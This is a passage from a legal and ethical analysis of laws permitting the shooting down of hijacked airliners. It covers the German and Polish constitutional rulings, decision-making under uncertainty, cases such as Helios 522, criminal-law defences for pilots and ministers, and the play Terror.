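The judges left open one exception, for attacks intended to destroy the state and its legal order. The exception depends on the attack's purpose, so even 70,000 deaths would not be enough by themselves. Those who think citizens may owe such a sacrifice sometimes point to conscription, since a state that drafts soldiers knows many will die. Beestermöller (2008), in *Darf der Staat doch Unschuldige opfern?*, replies that a state may conscript only its own citizens, so the comparison could not justify shooting down an aircraft with foreigners on board. Conscripts also usually have some chance of surviving the war.

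If parliament adopted a threshold, it would have to tell the minister and the pilots how to apply it. Section 14(3) contained no figure or ratio, and the government denied that the act involved weighing lives. The German Armed Forces Association told the judges that the provision did involve weighing lives but gave no precise criteria, which left soldiers caught between their duty to obey and their consciences.

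## Deciding on uncertain facts

A real minister has to decide from a radar track, perhaps a few words over the radio, and whatever two fighter pilots can see through the airliner's windows. In the standard hypothetical case, by contrast, everyone knows that the hijackers intend to crash the plane.

The pilots' union, Vereinigung Cockpit, told the Federal Constitutional Court that there is a limit to how close fighters can get to a suspicious aircraft, and that the information their pilots gather is vague at best, even in ideal weather. Officials may not even be sure that a serious incident has occurred. The union thought that any judgement of the hijackers' aims would generally "remain speculative until the end", and it feared that a minister would give the order to shoot too early.

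The cabin crew union said that a flight attendant who sees what the hijackers are doing has to get word to the cockpit, and someone there has to relay it to the ground and on to the minister. Each step can go wrong, and the situation in the cabin can change within seconds. The union concluded that the minister would generally be acting on suspicion. The judges found nothing unrealistic in either account, and added that the people on board might do something that made shooting the plane down unnecessary.

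The argument from uncertainty is separate from the one about dignity. The judges held it inconceivable that a statute could authorise the deliberate killing of innocent people in a hopeless situation, "especially when such uncertainties exist". The word "especially" implies that the ban would stand without the uncertainty. The argument from uncertainty would weaken if, for instance, cameras in the cabin sent reliable pictures to the ground, but under the dignity argument the shot is forbidden even if the minister is completely sure.

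The argument from uncertainty probably couldn't have invalidated the statute alone. The judges held that the danger of falling wreckage to people on the ground affects how a minister uses the power in a particular case, but not whether the power is valid. One could say the same about doubts over the hijackers' aims, because § 14(3) already allowed a shootdown only if the circumstances compelled the assumption of an attack, and a minister who isn't sure can decide not to order one.

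### How often an alarm is real

Real attacks are so rare that even officials who assess flights very accurately will usually be wrong when they conclude that one is an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that one alert in 1,000 is a real attack, and that officials judge correctly 99% of the time whether a flight is hostile. Out of 100,000 alerts, 100 are attacks, and officials recognise 99 of them. The other 99,900 are harmless, but officials mistake 1% of these, or 999 flights, for attacks. They therefore judge 1,098 flights to be attacks and are right about 99 of them, or roughly 9%.

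One in 1,000 may even be too high. *Homeland Security* (Elias, 2005), a briefing for the US Congress, counts almost 3,500 flights into restricted airspace around Washington between January 2003 and July 2005. The authorities sent aircraft to intercept 655 of them. All but one of the incidents were inadvertent. Pilots in such cases have typically gone around bad weather, made a navigational error or failed to check for new restrictions, according to *Homeland Security* (D'Agostino, 2005), testimony from Congress's audit office. But private and other non-airline aircraft accounted for about 88% of violations nationwide, so these figures are only a rough guide to airliners.

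In Europe, the usual cause of an alarm is an airliner that has stopped answering the radio. One European database recorded about 2,170 such incidents since 1999, and by one older estimate they led to around 90% of interceptions on the continent. UK Defence Journal reports more than 500 NATO scrambles in 2025, but that figure covers aircraft operating close to alliance airspace and is not a count of silent airliners. The international airline pilots' federation, IFALPA, complains in its position paper *Loss of Communication with ATC* (2021) that some countries have intercepted aircraft unnecessarily after a loss of contact, which can have many causes.

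These counts can't show whether 99% is realistic. The authorities have thousands of harmless flights from which to estimate how often they suspect an innocent crew, but so few attacks that they can only guess how often they would recognise a hijacker.

Slightly better information would make a large difference. If officials were right 99.4% of the time, the chance of an attack would be 14% when they found hostile intent. If they were right 99% of the time and an equally accurate, independent check also indicated an attack, the chance would be 91%.

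The second check is rarely independent of the first, though. On the flight from Corfu to Nuremberg, the radio silence and the hijacking code each made the other look more suspicious, but the airline blamed a radio fault.

### How likely an attack has to be

If the fighter pilot shoots in the standard case, 150 innocent people die whether or not there was going to be an attack. If the pilot holds fire, 1,150 die if the attack is real and nobody dies if it isn't. With a probability *p* of attack, the expected number of deaths from holding fire is 1,150 × *p*. Shooting lowers expected deaths only if this is more than 150, so *p* must be above 150/1,150, or about 13%. A 9% chance of attack is still serious, but the expected number of deaths from holding fire is then about 104, so the pilot should not shoot even on a simple count of lives.

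The threshold changes with the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Shooting lowers expected deaths above |
|---|---|
| Standard case | 13% |
| One-in-five chance that the passengers retake the aircraft and land it | 16% |
| Wreckage kills 50 people on the ground | 17% |
| Both of these | 22% |
| 800 of the 1,000 people leave the building in time | 43% |
| Everyone leaves the building in time | Never |

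If the passengers only manage to bring the aircraft down in open country, saving the people in the building but not themselves, the second figure is still about 16%.

Falling wreckage can kill people on the ground even if the flight was harmless, so the decision to fire requires more certainty. Witnesses told the judges that nobody should fire on an aircraft over a densely populated area if wreckage is certain to hurt people below. This makes it risky to wait for clearer evidence. Once an airliner is diving towards a tower, its pilot's intentions are fairly clear, but the fighters have only seconds left and the wreckage will fall on the city.

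Passing the threshold also justifies less than it seems to. Suppose there are 100 alerts, each with a 14% chance of being an attack. If the state shoots every time, 15,000 people on board die. If it never shoots, 16,100 people die on average. Shooting saves 1,100 lives on average, but 12,900 of the people it kills would otherwise have landed safely. A minister who justifies shooting by saying that the passengers would have died anyway therefore needs to be nearly certain of an attack, and 14% is far too low.

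Even certainty would not satisfy the judges, since their argument from dignity rules out comparing 150 deaths with 1,150 at all.

### What the fighters found over Athens

On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Larnaca for Prague via Athens with 121 people on board. The cabin did not pressurise properly, and the crew went silent about 13 minutes after take-off. The autopilot flew the programmed route over Athens airport at 34,000 feet and then circled at a holding point. Controllers alerted the air force at about 07:16 UTC, and two F-16s reached the airliner at 08:24. It had passed over the airport nearly an hour earlier, so a hijacker could already have hit almost any target in Athens.

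A silent airliner circling near a capital looks a lot like a renegade aircraft on radar. In one such case, a fighter pilot reported signs of a different explanation within about eight minutes. The captain's seat was empty, someone was slumped over the controls in the other seat, oxygen masks were hanging in the cabin, and three passengers sat motionless. This was far better information than the German pilots' union thought a fighter could provide.

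At 08:49, the fighter pilot saw a man without an oxygen mask enter the cockpit and sit in the captain's seat. The man did not respond to the fighter pilot's signals. About a minute later the left engine ran out of fuel, and the airliner turned steeply and began to descend. An investigator told Flight International that a student pilot had been trying to fly the aircraft to Athens while the flight crew were unconscious. At about 7,000 feet the man finally responded to the fighter pilot, but he only pointed downwards and did not follow the fighter. The airliner crashed into hills north-west of the airport, killing everyone on board.

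If the fighters had arrived 25 minutes later, they would have found a man at the controls trying to save the aircraft. Because he was ignoring them and descending near a capital, his behaviour would have met several of the tests for a hijacker.

### The governor's aircraft over Washington

On 9 June 2004, a turboprop with a faulty transponder was taking Kentucky's governor, Ernie Fletcher, to Washington for events surrounding Ronald Reagan's funeral. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Capitol Briefly Evacuated* reports that the military diverted two F-15s to investigate, and that the alarm led to the evacuation of the Capitol and the Supreme Court. According to Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Nearly Shot Down Plane Over D.C. Last Month* (2004), a summary of Washington Post reporting, NORAD's top general was on the telephone, ready to order an F-16 to shoot the aircraft down. Officials told CBS News that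 the fighters had been unable to get into position to fire.

According to AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, civilian controllers had known about the faulty transponder, and the pilot had stayed in contact with them throughout. So the uncertainty came from a failure to pass on information that officials already had.

Better systems can prevent some mistakes of this kind. A month later, a Federal Aviation Administration official told Congress that everyone monitoring flights into Washington now had access to the same radar system. "We don't believe it can happen again," she said, according to Fox News.

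Agencies still had trouble coordinating after they began sharing the radar picture. In the House Committee on Government Reform's *Controlling Restricted Airspace* (2005), the record of a hearing a year later, D'Agostino said her team had observed a lot of shouting on the agencies' shared emergency line, and that nobody could tell who was talking when several incidents happened at once. As many as seven agencies could be responding at the same time, and they had no agreed definition of an airspace violation. In May 2005, police had evacuated the Capitol again because of a student pilot, and the president did not hear about it until it was over.

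### Why doubt matters less when only attackers are aboard

The judges counted any remaining doubt against attackers who ignore a warning, because people who are wrongly suspected can easily turn away or land. Innocent occupants cannot resolve the doubt this way because they do not control the aircraft. When only attackers are on board, nobody on the ground has to rely on messages from a frightened cabin crew.

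Some people at the controls can't clear up the uncertainty because they are ill or barely able to fly, as the man in the Helios cockpit probably was. The governor's pilot cooperated with controllers throughout, but their information had not reached the people considering whether to shoot down the plane.

The judges also required only "no indications" of uninvolved people on board. A fighter pilot could easily miss a hostage lying on the floor of a small aircraft, so seeing no passengers does not establish that there are none. A stricter rule would require positive evidence that the aircraft carries only attackers, such as a reliable report from the airfield where they seized it.

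### Ways of stopping an attack without killing the passengers

The judges accepted parliament's view that other security measures cannot give absolute protection. But § 14(3) allowed shooting only when no other means was left, and each additional security measure makes that less likely.

Reinforced cockpit doors are the most important of these measures, because they can stop a hijacker before the aircraft becomes a weapon. But they also protect anyone already inside, including a pilot who intends to crash. In 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. On the flydubai flight, by contrast, the captain managed to unlock the door and let others in.

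Passengers have more reason to resist now than they did before 2001, when they could expect most hijackers to land. On United 93 they may have ended the attack before Cheney gave his order, but everyone on board died, while the flydubai passengers survived. A minister on the ground may not know that passengers are fighting back, and would have to consider that a missile might kill people who are about to succeed.

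Evacuation can save the people below without harming anyone in the aircraft, but only if officials know the target and have enough time. At the 2005 hearing, Congressman John Mica pointed out that an aircraft flying at 240 miles an hour, like the governor's, could reach the Capitol from outside the restricted zone within 20 minutes. At 500 miles an hour, it would cover the same distance in under ten.

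People may not be safer outside either. Eleanor Holmes Norton, Washington's delegate to Congress, thought the Capitol's solidly built basements might protect people better than the open street. One of her colleagues recalled more than 10,000 people running outside during past alarms. If moving people to a basement works as well as emptying the building, it raises the threshold for shooting in the same way and takes less time.

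Automatic landing systems are more developed than systems that resist hijackers. In 2020, American regulators approved Garmin's Autoland for a small turboprop. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can press a button, and the system picks an airport, flies there and lands. In December 2025 it landed a twin-engine aircraft in Colorado after a loss of cabin pressure, the first time it had handled a real emergency from start to finish. Airbus has tested automatic emergency diversion and landing on an A350. A similar system might have saved the people on the Helios flight, whose autopilot could fly to Athens and circle but could not land by itself.

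None of this would stop a hijacker, because a pilot can switch Autoland off. A hijack-resistant system would have to reject commands from the cockpit. In 2006 Boeing received a patent for an autopilot that nobody on board could override once it was active, but no airline is known to use one.

With such a system, a false alarm would lead to a diverted flight instead of 150 deaths. Suppose that taking control of an airliner always stops an attack but has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a crash that kills everyone on board. Using the standard case's figures, taking control lowers expected deaths if the chance of an attack is above about one in 7,700. Officials could therefore act on an ordinary alert without waiting to be sure. But pilots would lose the ability to overrule a faulty computer, and anyone who broke into the control link could seize an airliner from the ground.

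## The pilot and the minister who fire anyway

If a German defence minister ordered a full airliner shot down despite the 2006 judgment, and a pilot fired, prosecutors would have to investigate both. Bavaria's justice minister worked through such a case in a lecture at Augsburg three months after the ruling. *Auch über den Wolken dürfen Gesetze nicht grenzenlos sein* (Merk, 2006) starts from the point that anyone who deliberately shoots down an occupied aircraft clearly meets the definition of manslaughter, at least, many times over. Blätter likewise wrote that manslaughter committed to rescue people is still manslaughter.

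A court would then look for a justification and, if it found none, for an excuse. The pilot might go free either way, but a justification and an excuse have different consequences for the minister and for anyone who tries to stop the shot.

### Self-defence and necessity

Section 32 of the German Criminal Code allows people to use force against an unlawful attack on themselves or others, which covers killing the hijackers. In his lecture notes for law students in Freiburg, *Der verantwortungsausschließende Notstand und verwandte Fälle (Teil 2)*, Hefendehl adds that a rule on dangerous property covers destroying the aircraft. But self-defence permits harm only to an attacker, so it gives the pilot no defence for killing the passengers.

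Section 34, on necessity, looks more promising because the person harmed need not be an attacker. In juris's English translation of the code, someone who averts a present danger does not act unlawfully if the interest they protect "substantially outweighs the one interfered with". German courts and many scholars refuse to weigh a thousand lives against 150, reasoning that the value of a human life is infinite and adding further lives cannot increase it.

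The courts have held to this even when the number of lives supposedly at stake was far larger. In the "Cat King" case of 1988, a man believed that an evil being would kill millions of people unless he killed a particular woman. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, held that even a danger to millions would not have justified killing her, as Schulze Zurmussen (2026) recounts in *Ferdinand von Schirach*.

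Commentators disagree about whether the 2006 judgment also rules out using § 34 to justify the shot. One argument is that the judges held that parliament may not classify such a shot as lawful, and § 34 is itself an act of parliament, so it cannot do in general words what § 14(3) could not do specifically. The other side can answer that § 34 only limits what a court may punish and gives the state no power to shoot.

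### The case for calling the shot lawful

A considerable minority of scholars think shooting the plane down can be justified. Volker Erb and Ulfrid Neumann give a legal form to the argument that the passengers are doomed anyway. Erb argues that the hijackers have already decided the passengers' fate, and that a law permitting the shot only keeps others from dying with them. Neumann says he is comparing only how much protection is still possible for each life, which for the passengers is almost none, and not how much protection each life deserves.

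Merk explains the idea with two textbook cases. In the first, two people are in a balloon basket that can carry only one, and one pushes the other out. Either could have survived, so whoever pushes first chooses who dies. In the second, a climber cuts the rope holding a partner, as Simon Yates did. Unless the climber cuts the rope, both will die, and only the climber can be saved. Merk accepts that the hijacked aircraft is like the climbing case, but she still rejects the justification.

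Merk discusses two objections by Claus Roxin, a leading criminal lawyer. The practical objection is that nobody can be sure the passengers would die anyway. Merk finds this unconvincing because the law relies on forecasts all the time. For example, you may shoot a gunman who is taking aim at someone, even though his gun might jam. The comparison is only partly apt, because the gunman, unlike the passengers, created the doubt himself.

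Roxin objects in principle that the law protects a doomed life as much as any other, and that an exception here would be hard to limit. Merk asks whether doctors might then be allowed to kill a dying patient for organs, although a surgeon, unlike the pilot, would be using the victim. Erb concedes that his view allows people to actively shorten someone else's life, which most German criminal lawyers do not accept.

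Klaus Rogall and Walter Gropp argue instead from defensive necessity. Under § 228 of the Civil Code, you may destroy someone else's property to avert a danger it poses, if the damage is not out of proportion to the danger. Lawyers have extended the idea to people who endanger others through no fault of their own, as when a doctor kills a child during birth to save the mother. Rogall and Gropp apply it to the passengers. Hefendehl objects in his notes, much as Pawlik does, that the passengers neither created the danger nor increased it.

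Hartleb makes a third argument, which has found little support. The Basic Law gives citizens a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, and Hartleb derives from that right a duty to give up one's life for the community in an emergency. This is an odd use of a clause meant to limit the state's powers.

### Why it matters whether the shot is lawful

Merk imagines a second fighter pilot who shoots down the first to save the airliner. If the first pilot has a justification, he is acting lawfully, so the second pilot cannot claim to be defending the passengers by attacking him. If the first pilot has only an excuse, his attack on the passengers is unlawful, and the second pilot may defend them even if thousands of people on the ground die as a result.

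Merk calls this a strange result. Roxin and Christian Jäger would avoid it by denying the right to defend others in such extreme conflicts. Hefendehl's notes also give the opposite answer, which seems more consistent. Lawyers refuse to call the shot lawful partly to preserve the passengers' right to defend themselves, so they have to accept that somebody may help them.

The distinction also affects the minister. Under the Criminal Code, someone who intentionally induces another person to commit an unlawful act faces the same penalty as the offender, and a court judges each by their own guilt. If the shot is lawful, the minister has not induced a crime, but if the pilot merely has an excuse, the minister has induced an unlawful killing and needs a separate excuse.

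### An excuse that is not in the code

Section 35 excuses someone who commits an unlawful act to avert a danger to life, limb or liberty, but only if the danger threatens that person, a relative or someone close to them. It therefore doesn't excuse a minister who wants to save 1,000 strangers.

Merk points out that a minister in the target building would qualify for the excuse in § 35, and recalls that the Pentagon was a target in 2001. If the law excuses people who kill to save themselves, she asks, why should it punish someone who kills to save hundreds of others? One answer is that § 35 makes allowance for fear, not for good intentions. Her example is also weakened by an exception in § 35, which denies the excuse to people whose legal position requires them to accept the danger, typically soldiers. A fighter pilot might therefore be unable to rely on § 35 even if he fired to save his own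 life.

Most scholars fill the gap with an unwritten excuse for extreme conflicts of duty, since the code's list of excuses is not exhaustive. The excuse became important after the war, when courts tried doctors who had taken part in the Nazi programme of killing psychiatric patients so that they could save some of the patients.

One of these doctors, whom Hefendehl's notes call Dr P., took charge of several institutions in 1941. The Reich interior ministry sent lists of patients for "transfer" to Hadamar, where they were to die in a gas chamber. The guidelines allowed him to remove only about 5% of the names, but he removed 25 to 30%. He sent some patients home to their families and placed others in church institutions. He saved 30 to 40 young people by falsely certifying that they could be educated, and had another 200 patients brought back from Hesse. But he carried out part of his instructions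 for the rest.

In a decision reported in 1953, the Federal Court of Justice held that the doctor had knowingly assisted in the murder of the patients he gave up. Saving as many as he could did not justify his assistance, and the patients were not close to him in the sense of today's § 35. Yet Merk notes that if doctors like him had refused, the regime would have replaced them with willing helpers and all the patients would have died. Kristian Kühl, who wrote a standard textbook, concludes that these doctors had an excuse even though they chose which patients to give up.

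Kühl's reasoning depends on the fact that everyone would otherwise have died, and in that respect the doctors' case is close to the standard aircraft case. It can't depend on saving more people than one sacrifices, because Dr P. left more names on the lists than he removed.

In Welzel's 1951 case, a railwayman diverts a runaway goods wagon onto a siding, where it kills workers. This case is different because the workers were safe until he moved the points. Roxin and Luís Greco would deny him even an excuse, because people would lose confidence in the law if others could shift a danger onto them without punishment.

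The aircraft case resembles the doctors' case only if the passengers would die anyway. The better their chances of landing safely, the more they resemble the workers on the siding. If the minister and the pilot are wrong about the attack, § 35 offers a possible model. Someone who mistakenly believes in facts that would have provided an excuse is punishable only if they could have avoided the mistake, and then receives a reduced sentence. If a court extended this rule to the unwritten excuse, the outcome of a trial over a harmless airliner would depend largely on what the minister could have found out in time.

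Scholars also disagree about why the pilot should go unpunished. Hans Joachim Hirsch, in a commentary on the code, thought the law cannot blame people who bring themselves to act in such a conflict to prevent a greater disaster. Roxin and Jäger think the pilot is guilty but that punishing him would serve no purpose, either for him or as a deterrent to others.

A minister's claim to the excuse is less certain. Horst Dreier, who had criticised the object formula, raised this doubt about state officials in 2007. Hefendehl explains the doctors' excuse partly by their sense of a moral duty to oppose a criminal regime, whereas a defence minister commands the state's own forces. Some supporters also base the excuse on the idea that nobody could foresee such a case, but a government that has set up a special centre to deal with renegade aircraft can hardly claim that. Anyone who programs the decision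 in advance would face a similar difficulty.

### The minister who announced it in advance

Franz Josef Jung, a Christian Democrat, was defence minister when the judges ruled. Less than three weeks later he told the newspaper B.Z. that he would rely on unwritten necessity to order a shoot-down if the population were in immediate danger. He repeated this to the magazine Focus in September 2007, adding that in an emergency he would need "a method that goes above the law", according to DW's *Breach of Constitution?* (2007).

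Burkhard Hirsch, who had brought the case against the statute, said no minister in the history of the Federal Republic had ever openly declared that he would order a crime. Dieter Wiefelspütz, a Social Democrat in Jung's own coalition, accused Jung of counting on a breach of the constitution. The Christian Democrats' defence spokesman, Bernd Siebert, said Jung had the party's full support. Mail & Guardian's *Minister ready to shoot down hijacked planes* (2007) reports calls for Jung's resignation in an emotional session of the Bundestag.

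Jung wanted to use the excuse as a justification. It might save him from prison afterwards, but Hefendehl stresses that it cannot be a legal basis for shooting down an aircraft. Jung also said that other rules applied if there was "a common danger" or a threat to the democratic order. A "common danger" covers far more than the exception the judges had left open for attacks on the state itself.

He had also told Focus that he and the air force leadership had agreed to use only pilots willing to carry out such an order. The association of fighter jet crews responded by advising pilots not to obey it.

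The Bundesregierung (2008), in its reply to questions from the Greens, denied that Jung had told anyone to ask pilots what they would do, or that other superiors had asked them. It said soldiers in one fighter wing had confirmed this to parliament's commissioner for the armed forces. The denial is hard to reconcile with what Jung told Focus, unless the air force selected willing pilots without asking them.

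### When a soldier may or must refuse

German soldiers generally have to obey orders, but § 11 of the Soldiers Act makes exceptions. They may refuse an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose, and they must refuse one if carrying it out would be a crime. A soldier who obeys a criminal order is guilty only if he realises that he is committing a crime or if this is obvious from the circumstances he knows.

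The constitutional court found that shooting down innocent passengers violates their dignity, so a pilot has good grounds for refusing an order to fire. If most criminal lawyers are right that the shot is unlawful, he probably has to refuse. The minister's excuse would not help the pilot, because an excuse covers only the person who has it. The pilot could still argue that the crime was not obvious, since Erb and others consider the shot lawful, but that would be hard to argue for someone who knows about the judgment and whose job includes preparing for renegade aircraft.

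The Greens asked the German government whether soldiers would have to obey an order to shoot down a renegade aircraft. The government answered that the defence minister "issues only lawful orders" and confirmed that soldiers must obey lawful orders. Neither answer would help a pilot who had to decide whether the order was lawful.

Soldiers can also appeal to conscience. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted Major Florian Pfaff, who had refused to work on military software because he feared it would support the war in Iraq. According to Humanistische Union's *Ein Ministerium windet sich* (2007), the defence ministry did not accept the principle, insisting that professional soldiers had voluntarily accepted tighter limits and that a mission decided by politicians ultimately came first. A pilot who refused on grounds of conscience to fire could therefore expect a dispute with the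 ministry, but the court's decision would support him.

### What audiences decided in "Terror"

Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror*, which opened in October 2015, puts such a pilot, Major Lars Koch, on trial for murdering the 164 people aboard an airliner, and the audience votes on the verdict. Schulze Zurmussen reports that by late 2025 the play's website listed 123 theatres in 32 countries and 603,129 theatregoers.

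The 164 people killed were 155 passengers, six crew and three terrorists, according to *Terror* (Thommen 2026), a Zurich law professor's class on the play. So even if Koch is guilty of killing the passengers and crew, self-defence should clear him of three of the 164 counts.

Broadcasters in five countries showed the film version on 17 October 2016. DW's *Hero or murderer?* (2016) reports that it drew 6.88 million viewers in Germany. The German vote was 86.9% for acquittal, and the results in Austria and Switzerland were similar. German theatre audiences were much more divided, with an acquittal rate that Hefendehl puts at just under 60%.

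This gap of about 27 percentage points is a reason not to treat either figure as the public's settled view. Television viewers had to phone in or go online to vote, so their result reflects the views of those who cared enough to do so. Theatregoers are not a random sample either, and they saw a different production.

Lawyers objected mainly to the choice given to the audience. Thomas Fischer, then a federal judge, called the broadcast a manipulation of the public because viewers could only acquit Koch or send him to prison for life. *ARD ‒ Politische Miss-Bildung durch „Terror ‒ Ihr Urteil*, a critique of the programme, called the bare choice between "guilty" and "innocent" alien to the law. Schulze Zurmussen doubts that murder was the right charge, though manslaughter clearly fits. She also notes that the play never explains the difference between a justification and an excuse.

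That omission makes the vote very hard to interpret. The presiding judge asks the audience whether Koch was *allowed* to disregard the constitution and the Constitutional Court, which concerns whether the shot was lawful, but the audience then votes on his guilt. Someone who thinks the shot was unlawful but that nobody should punish Koch has to answer no to the judge's question and still vote to acquit him. DW made the same mistake when it reported that the votes for acquittal meant Koch "had made the right decision".

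Schulze Zurmussen sees a conflict between the audience's moral intuition and the likely legal result. The conflict may be smaller than she suggests, because most German scholars would also let such a pilot go unpunished. But Koch is not an easy case for them, because he knew that the passengers were trying to overpower the hijackers and so could not be sure that they would die anyway.

Koch also fired against orders, whereas Jung proposed to give the order himself. Jung still repeated his position in the television discussion after the film. A viewer could forgive a pilot who made a terrible decision alone in a few minutes without wanting a minister to plan for it. To find out whether the public wants ministers to have the power to order a shootdown, a pollster would have to ask a random sample about it separately from what should happen to the pilot.

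## Other legal systems, human rights courts and the law of war

Poland adopted a shoot-down law in July 2004, half a year before Germany's took effect. Kulesza (2008), in *Zestrzelenie samolotu typu renegade a poszanowanie podstawowych praw człowieka*, writes that the public and the legal profession hardly noticed it. Article 122a of the Aviation Law allowed the destruction of a civil aircraft if state security required it and the air defence command found that someone was using the aircraft for unlawful acts, in particular a terrorist attack from the air. The defence minister made the decision.

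Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck the article down on 30 September 2008, in case K 44/07. The Tribunal's summary (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *Możliwość zestrzelenia samolotu pasażerskiego*, 2008) lists five judges and no dissent. The First President of the Supreme Court brought the case and, unlike the German complainants, did not have to show that the law affected anyone personally. The defence minister and the speaker of the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, defended the article. The interior minister and the prosecutor general thought it unconstitutional.

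### A power wider than parliament had planned

The government's draft covered only terrorist attacks from the air. According to the full judgment, Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 30 września 2008 r. Sygn. akt K 44/07* (2008), the Senate added the words "unlawful acts" to match a provision in another statute. The Sejm accepted the change with almost no debate because its members thought it only affected the wording. Read literally, the final text let the minister destroy an airliner for carrying smuggled goods.

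It was also unclear whether fighters had to warn the aircraft first. The defence minister assured the judges that they always would, but the border protection act, which set out the procedure, listed terrorist use among the cases in which the armed forces could fire immediately. A three-step scale of suspicion (suspected, probable and confirmed renegade) appeared only in a government regulation, and the judges doubted that this was the right place for rules that could lead to several hundred deaths.

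These defects would have been enough to void Article 122a, but parliament could have repaired them with a better text. Like their German colleagues, the judges also considered the passengers, to settle whether any such law was permissible. They saw no need to rule on one of the German grounds, whether the armed forces may take on a police task, because they had already found other violations.

### Where the Polish and German reasons differ

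The Polish judgment's passage on dignity closely follows the German court's 2006 judgment. The Polish judges borrowed its language about treating people as things, rejected several of the same defences, and had much less serious doubts about shooting down an aircraft carrying only attackers.

The Polish ruling relies more heavily on the right to life. The judges accepted that this right can be limited, but only where one person's life cannot be reconciled with another's. They called this requirement a symmetry between what the state sacrifices and what it saves. It rules out killing anyone to protect property, the environment or even other people's health. The standard case meets the requirement because lives are at stake on both sides, so the judges needed a further reason and gave two. The first is that nobody may rank lives by age, health or expected length. The second is that the danger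 to people on the ground is practically always hypothetical, while a missile means almost certain death for those on board.

The second reason doesn't apply if the facts are certain. The ruling then rests on the claim that a state denies innocent people's right to life altogether if it gives itself a right to kill them, even to save others. Supporters of shooting down the plane reject that claim, so the Polish ruling adds little for them to answer beyond the German one.

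The judges also gave practical reasons. The authorities told them that an airliner could reach Warsaw from the border in 15 to 25 minutes. Air defences needed 20 to 25 minutes to react, and up to 40 with the full procedure. Fighters could not intercept an aircraft in time if it came from the east, north or north-east. The judges concluded that in many cases the law would not even achieve its purpose. This is a reason to doubt the law's usefulness, but it would no longer apply if Poland moved its fighters or bought faster ones.

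The judges also suggested that passengers who know the air force may shoot them down could lose the will to fight the hijackers. The judges offered no evidence for this, and the opposite seems just as likely, since passengers who expect to be shot down have more reason to retake the cockpit quickly.

Their reply to the argument that the hijackers alone endangered the passengers is even weaker. They said that a hijacking also reflects the state's failure to protect those on board. But the same failure endangers the people in the building, so it is no reason to save one group rather than the other.

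### Necessity after the ruling

The judges ended by pointing out that the state still had legal means. Self-defence covers shooting down an aircraft that carries only attackers, and necessity may cover shooting down one with innocent people on board. In the second case, the person acting for the state must decide on the particular facts and take responsibility for the outcome. That person may then be found not to blame, but the killing cannot be made lawful in advance.

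Polish criminal law shares the German distinction between a justification and an excuse, but makes the excuse easier to reach. The excuse in Article 26 of the Criminal Code covers someone who averts an immediate danger by sacrificing something not clearly more valuable than what they save. It isn't limited to people rescuing themselves or their relatives, so a minister who saves strangers would not need an unwritten rule to be excused. But it doesn't apply to anyone who had a special duty to protect what they sacrificed, even at risk to themselves. A prosecutor could argue that soldiers owe passengers such a duty.

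*The Constitutional Tribunal and terrorism* (Szczepański, 2012) treats necessity and self-defence as tools that state authorities can still use to respond to a hijacking. This is too strong when innocent people are on board. An excuse protects a defendant, and a government that counts on one beforehand is doing what Franz Josef Jung did in Germany. Kulesza, who is more careful, thinks no statute could make the decision to shoot lawful and that legislators should leave it to the conscience of the person in charge. This avoids authorising the killing, but a pilot cannot know beforehand whether a court would excuse him.

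### Polish law today

Parliament rewrote the rules in July 2023 and moved the scale of suspicion into the border protection act. In the consolidated text that the Sejm published in July 2026, each step permits a stronger response:

- **Suspected renegade.** The aircraft's intentions are unclear, or it shows at least two of twelve signs, such as radio silence, a departure from the flight plan or a hijacking code. Fighters may intercept it.
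- **Probable renegade.** It ignores further instructions or the fighters' signals, for example. Fighters may fire warning shots.
- **Confirmed renegade.** It has disobeyed after interception, and the available information confirms "without any doubt" that someone means to use it for a terrorist attack.

Polish law allows a confirmed renegade aircraft to be destroyed only if nothing else can prevent the attack and the aircraft carries only the attackers or nobody at all, so a single hostage aboard rules it out. The Operational Commander of the Armed Forces, a general, now makes the decision instead of the defence minister. He does so by issuing an order, which must also name a weapon that keeps unwanted damage to a minimum. Poland could more easily leave this decision to a soldier once the law no longer required a choice between innocent lives.

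Under Article 18be, fighters must escort a hijacked aircraft with passengers on board until it lands or leaves Polish airspace. The article makes no provision for the hijackers flying it into a building, and Parliament tacitly accepted that the fighters would not stop them.

Urząd Lotnictwa Cywilnego's *Biuletyn Bezpieczeństwa w Lotnictwie Cywilnym* (2026), a safety bulletin from the Polish civil aviation authority, points out that the rules apply only to foreign aircraft that enter Poland unlawfully. They do not cover a Polish airliner seized on a domestic flight, although the judges had worried about attackers who take over an aircraft just after take-off, as in 2001. Anyone who fired on such an aircraft would have to rely on the general law, even if only attackers were aboard.

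The most recent amendments do not change the passenger rule. Under the Sejm's *Ustawa z dnia 18 grudnia 2025 r. o zmianie niektórych ustaw* (2026), the commander must tell the president at once about a decision to fire, and the treasury pays for damage to third parties.

### States that allow the shot

Kulesza lists Russia and Hungary among the countries with laws similar to Poland's first one. Other governments have kept the option open without a detailed statute. The United States, for example, has left the decision to the president and officers with delegated authority.

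| State | Who decides | Innocent occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | The armed forces, under government regulations | Not mentioned in the statute |
| India | The cabinet's security committee, or one senior minister or air force officer if time is short | No exemption |
| France | The prime minister | No separate public rule |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister or a designated minister | No separate public rule |
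| Belgium and the Netherlands | A minister of the country below the aircraft | No exemption in their joint agreement |
| Luxembourg | Nobody, because it does not permit lethal force | Protected in every case |

Russia's counter-terrorism law of March 2006 goes furthest. Article 7 directs the armed forces to destroy an aircraft that disobeys orders to land if there is a real danger to human life or of an environmental catastrophe. The same applies when they have reliable information that someone has seized an aircraft or may use it for a terrorist act, and attempts to make it land have failed. The article is worded as an instruction, whereas the German and Polish laws only gave permission. It also lets the state kill passengers to prevent an environmental catastrophe, which fails the Polish test of symmetry.

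India's cabinet adopted its policy in August 2005, almost six years after hijackers took an Indian Airlines flight to Kandahar and exchanged its passengers for prisoners. According to Indian press reports, the prime minister, the defence minister or the home minister may decide alone if the committee cannot meet, and a senior air force officer may do so in an extreme emergency. Germany's law had not allowed anyone below the defence minister to decide.

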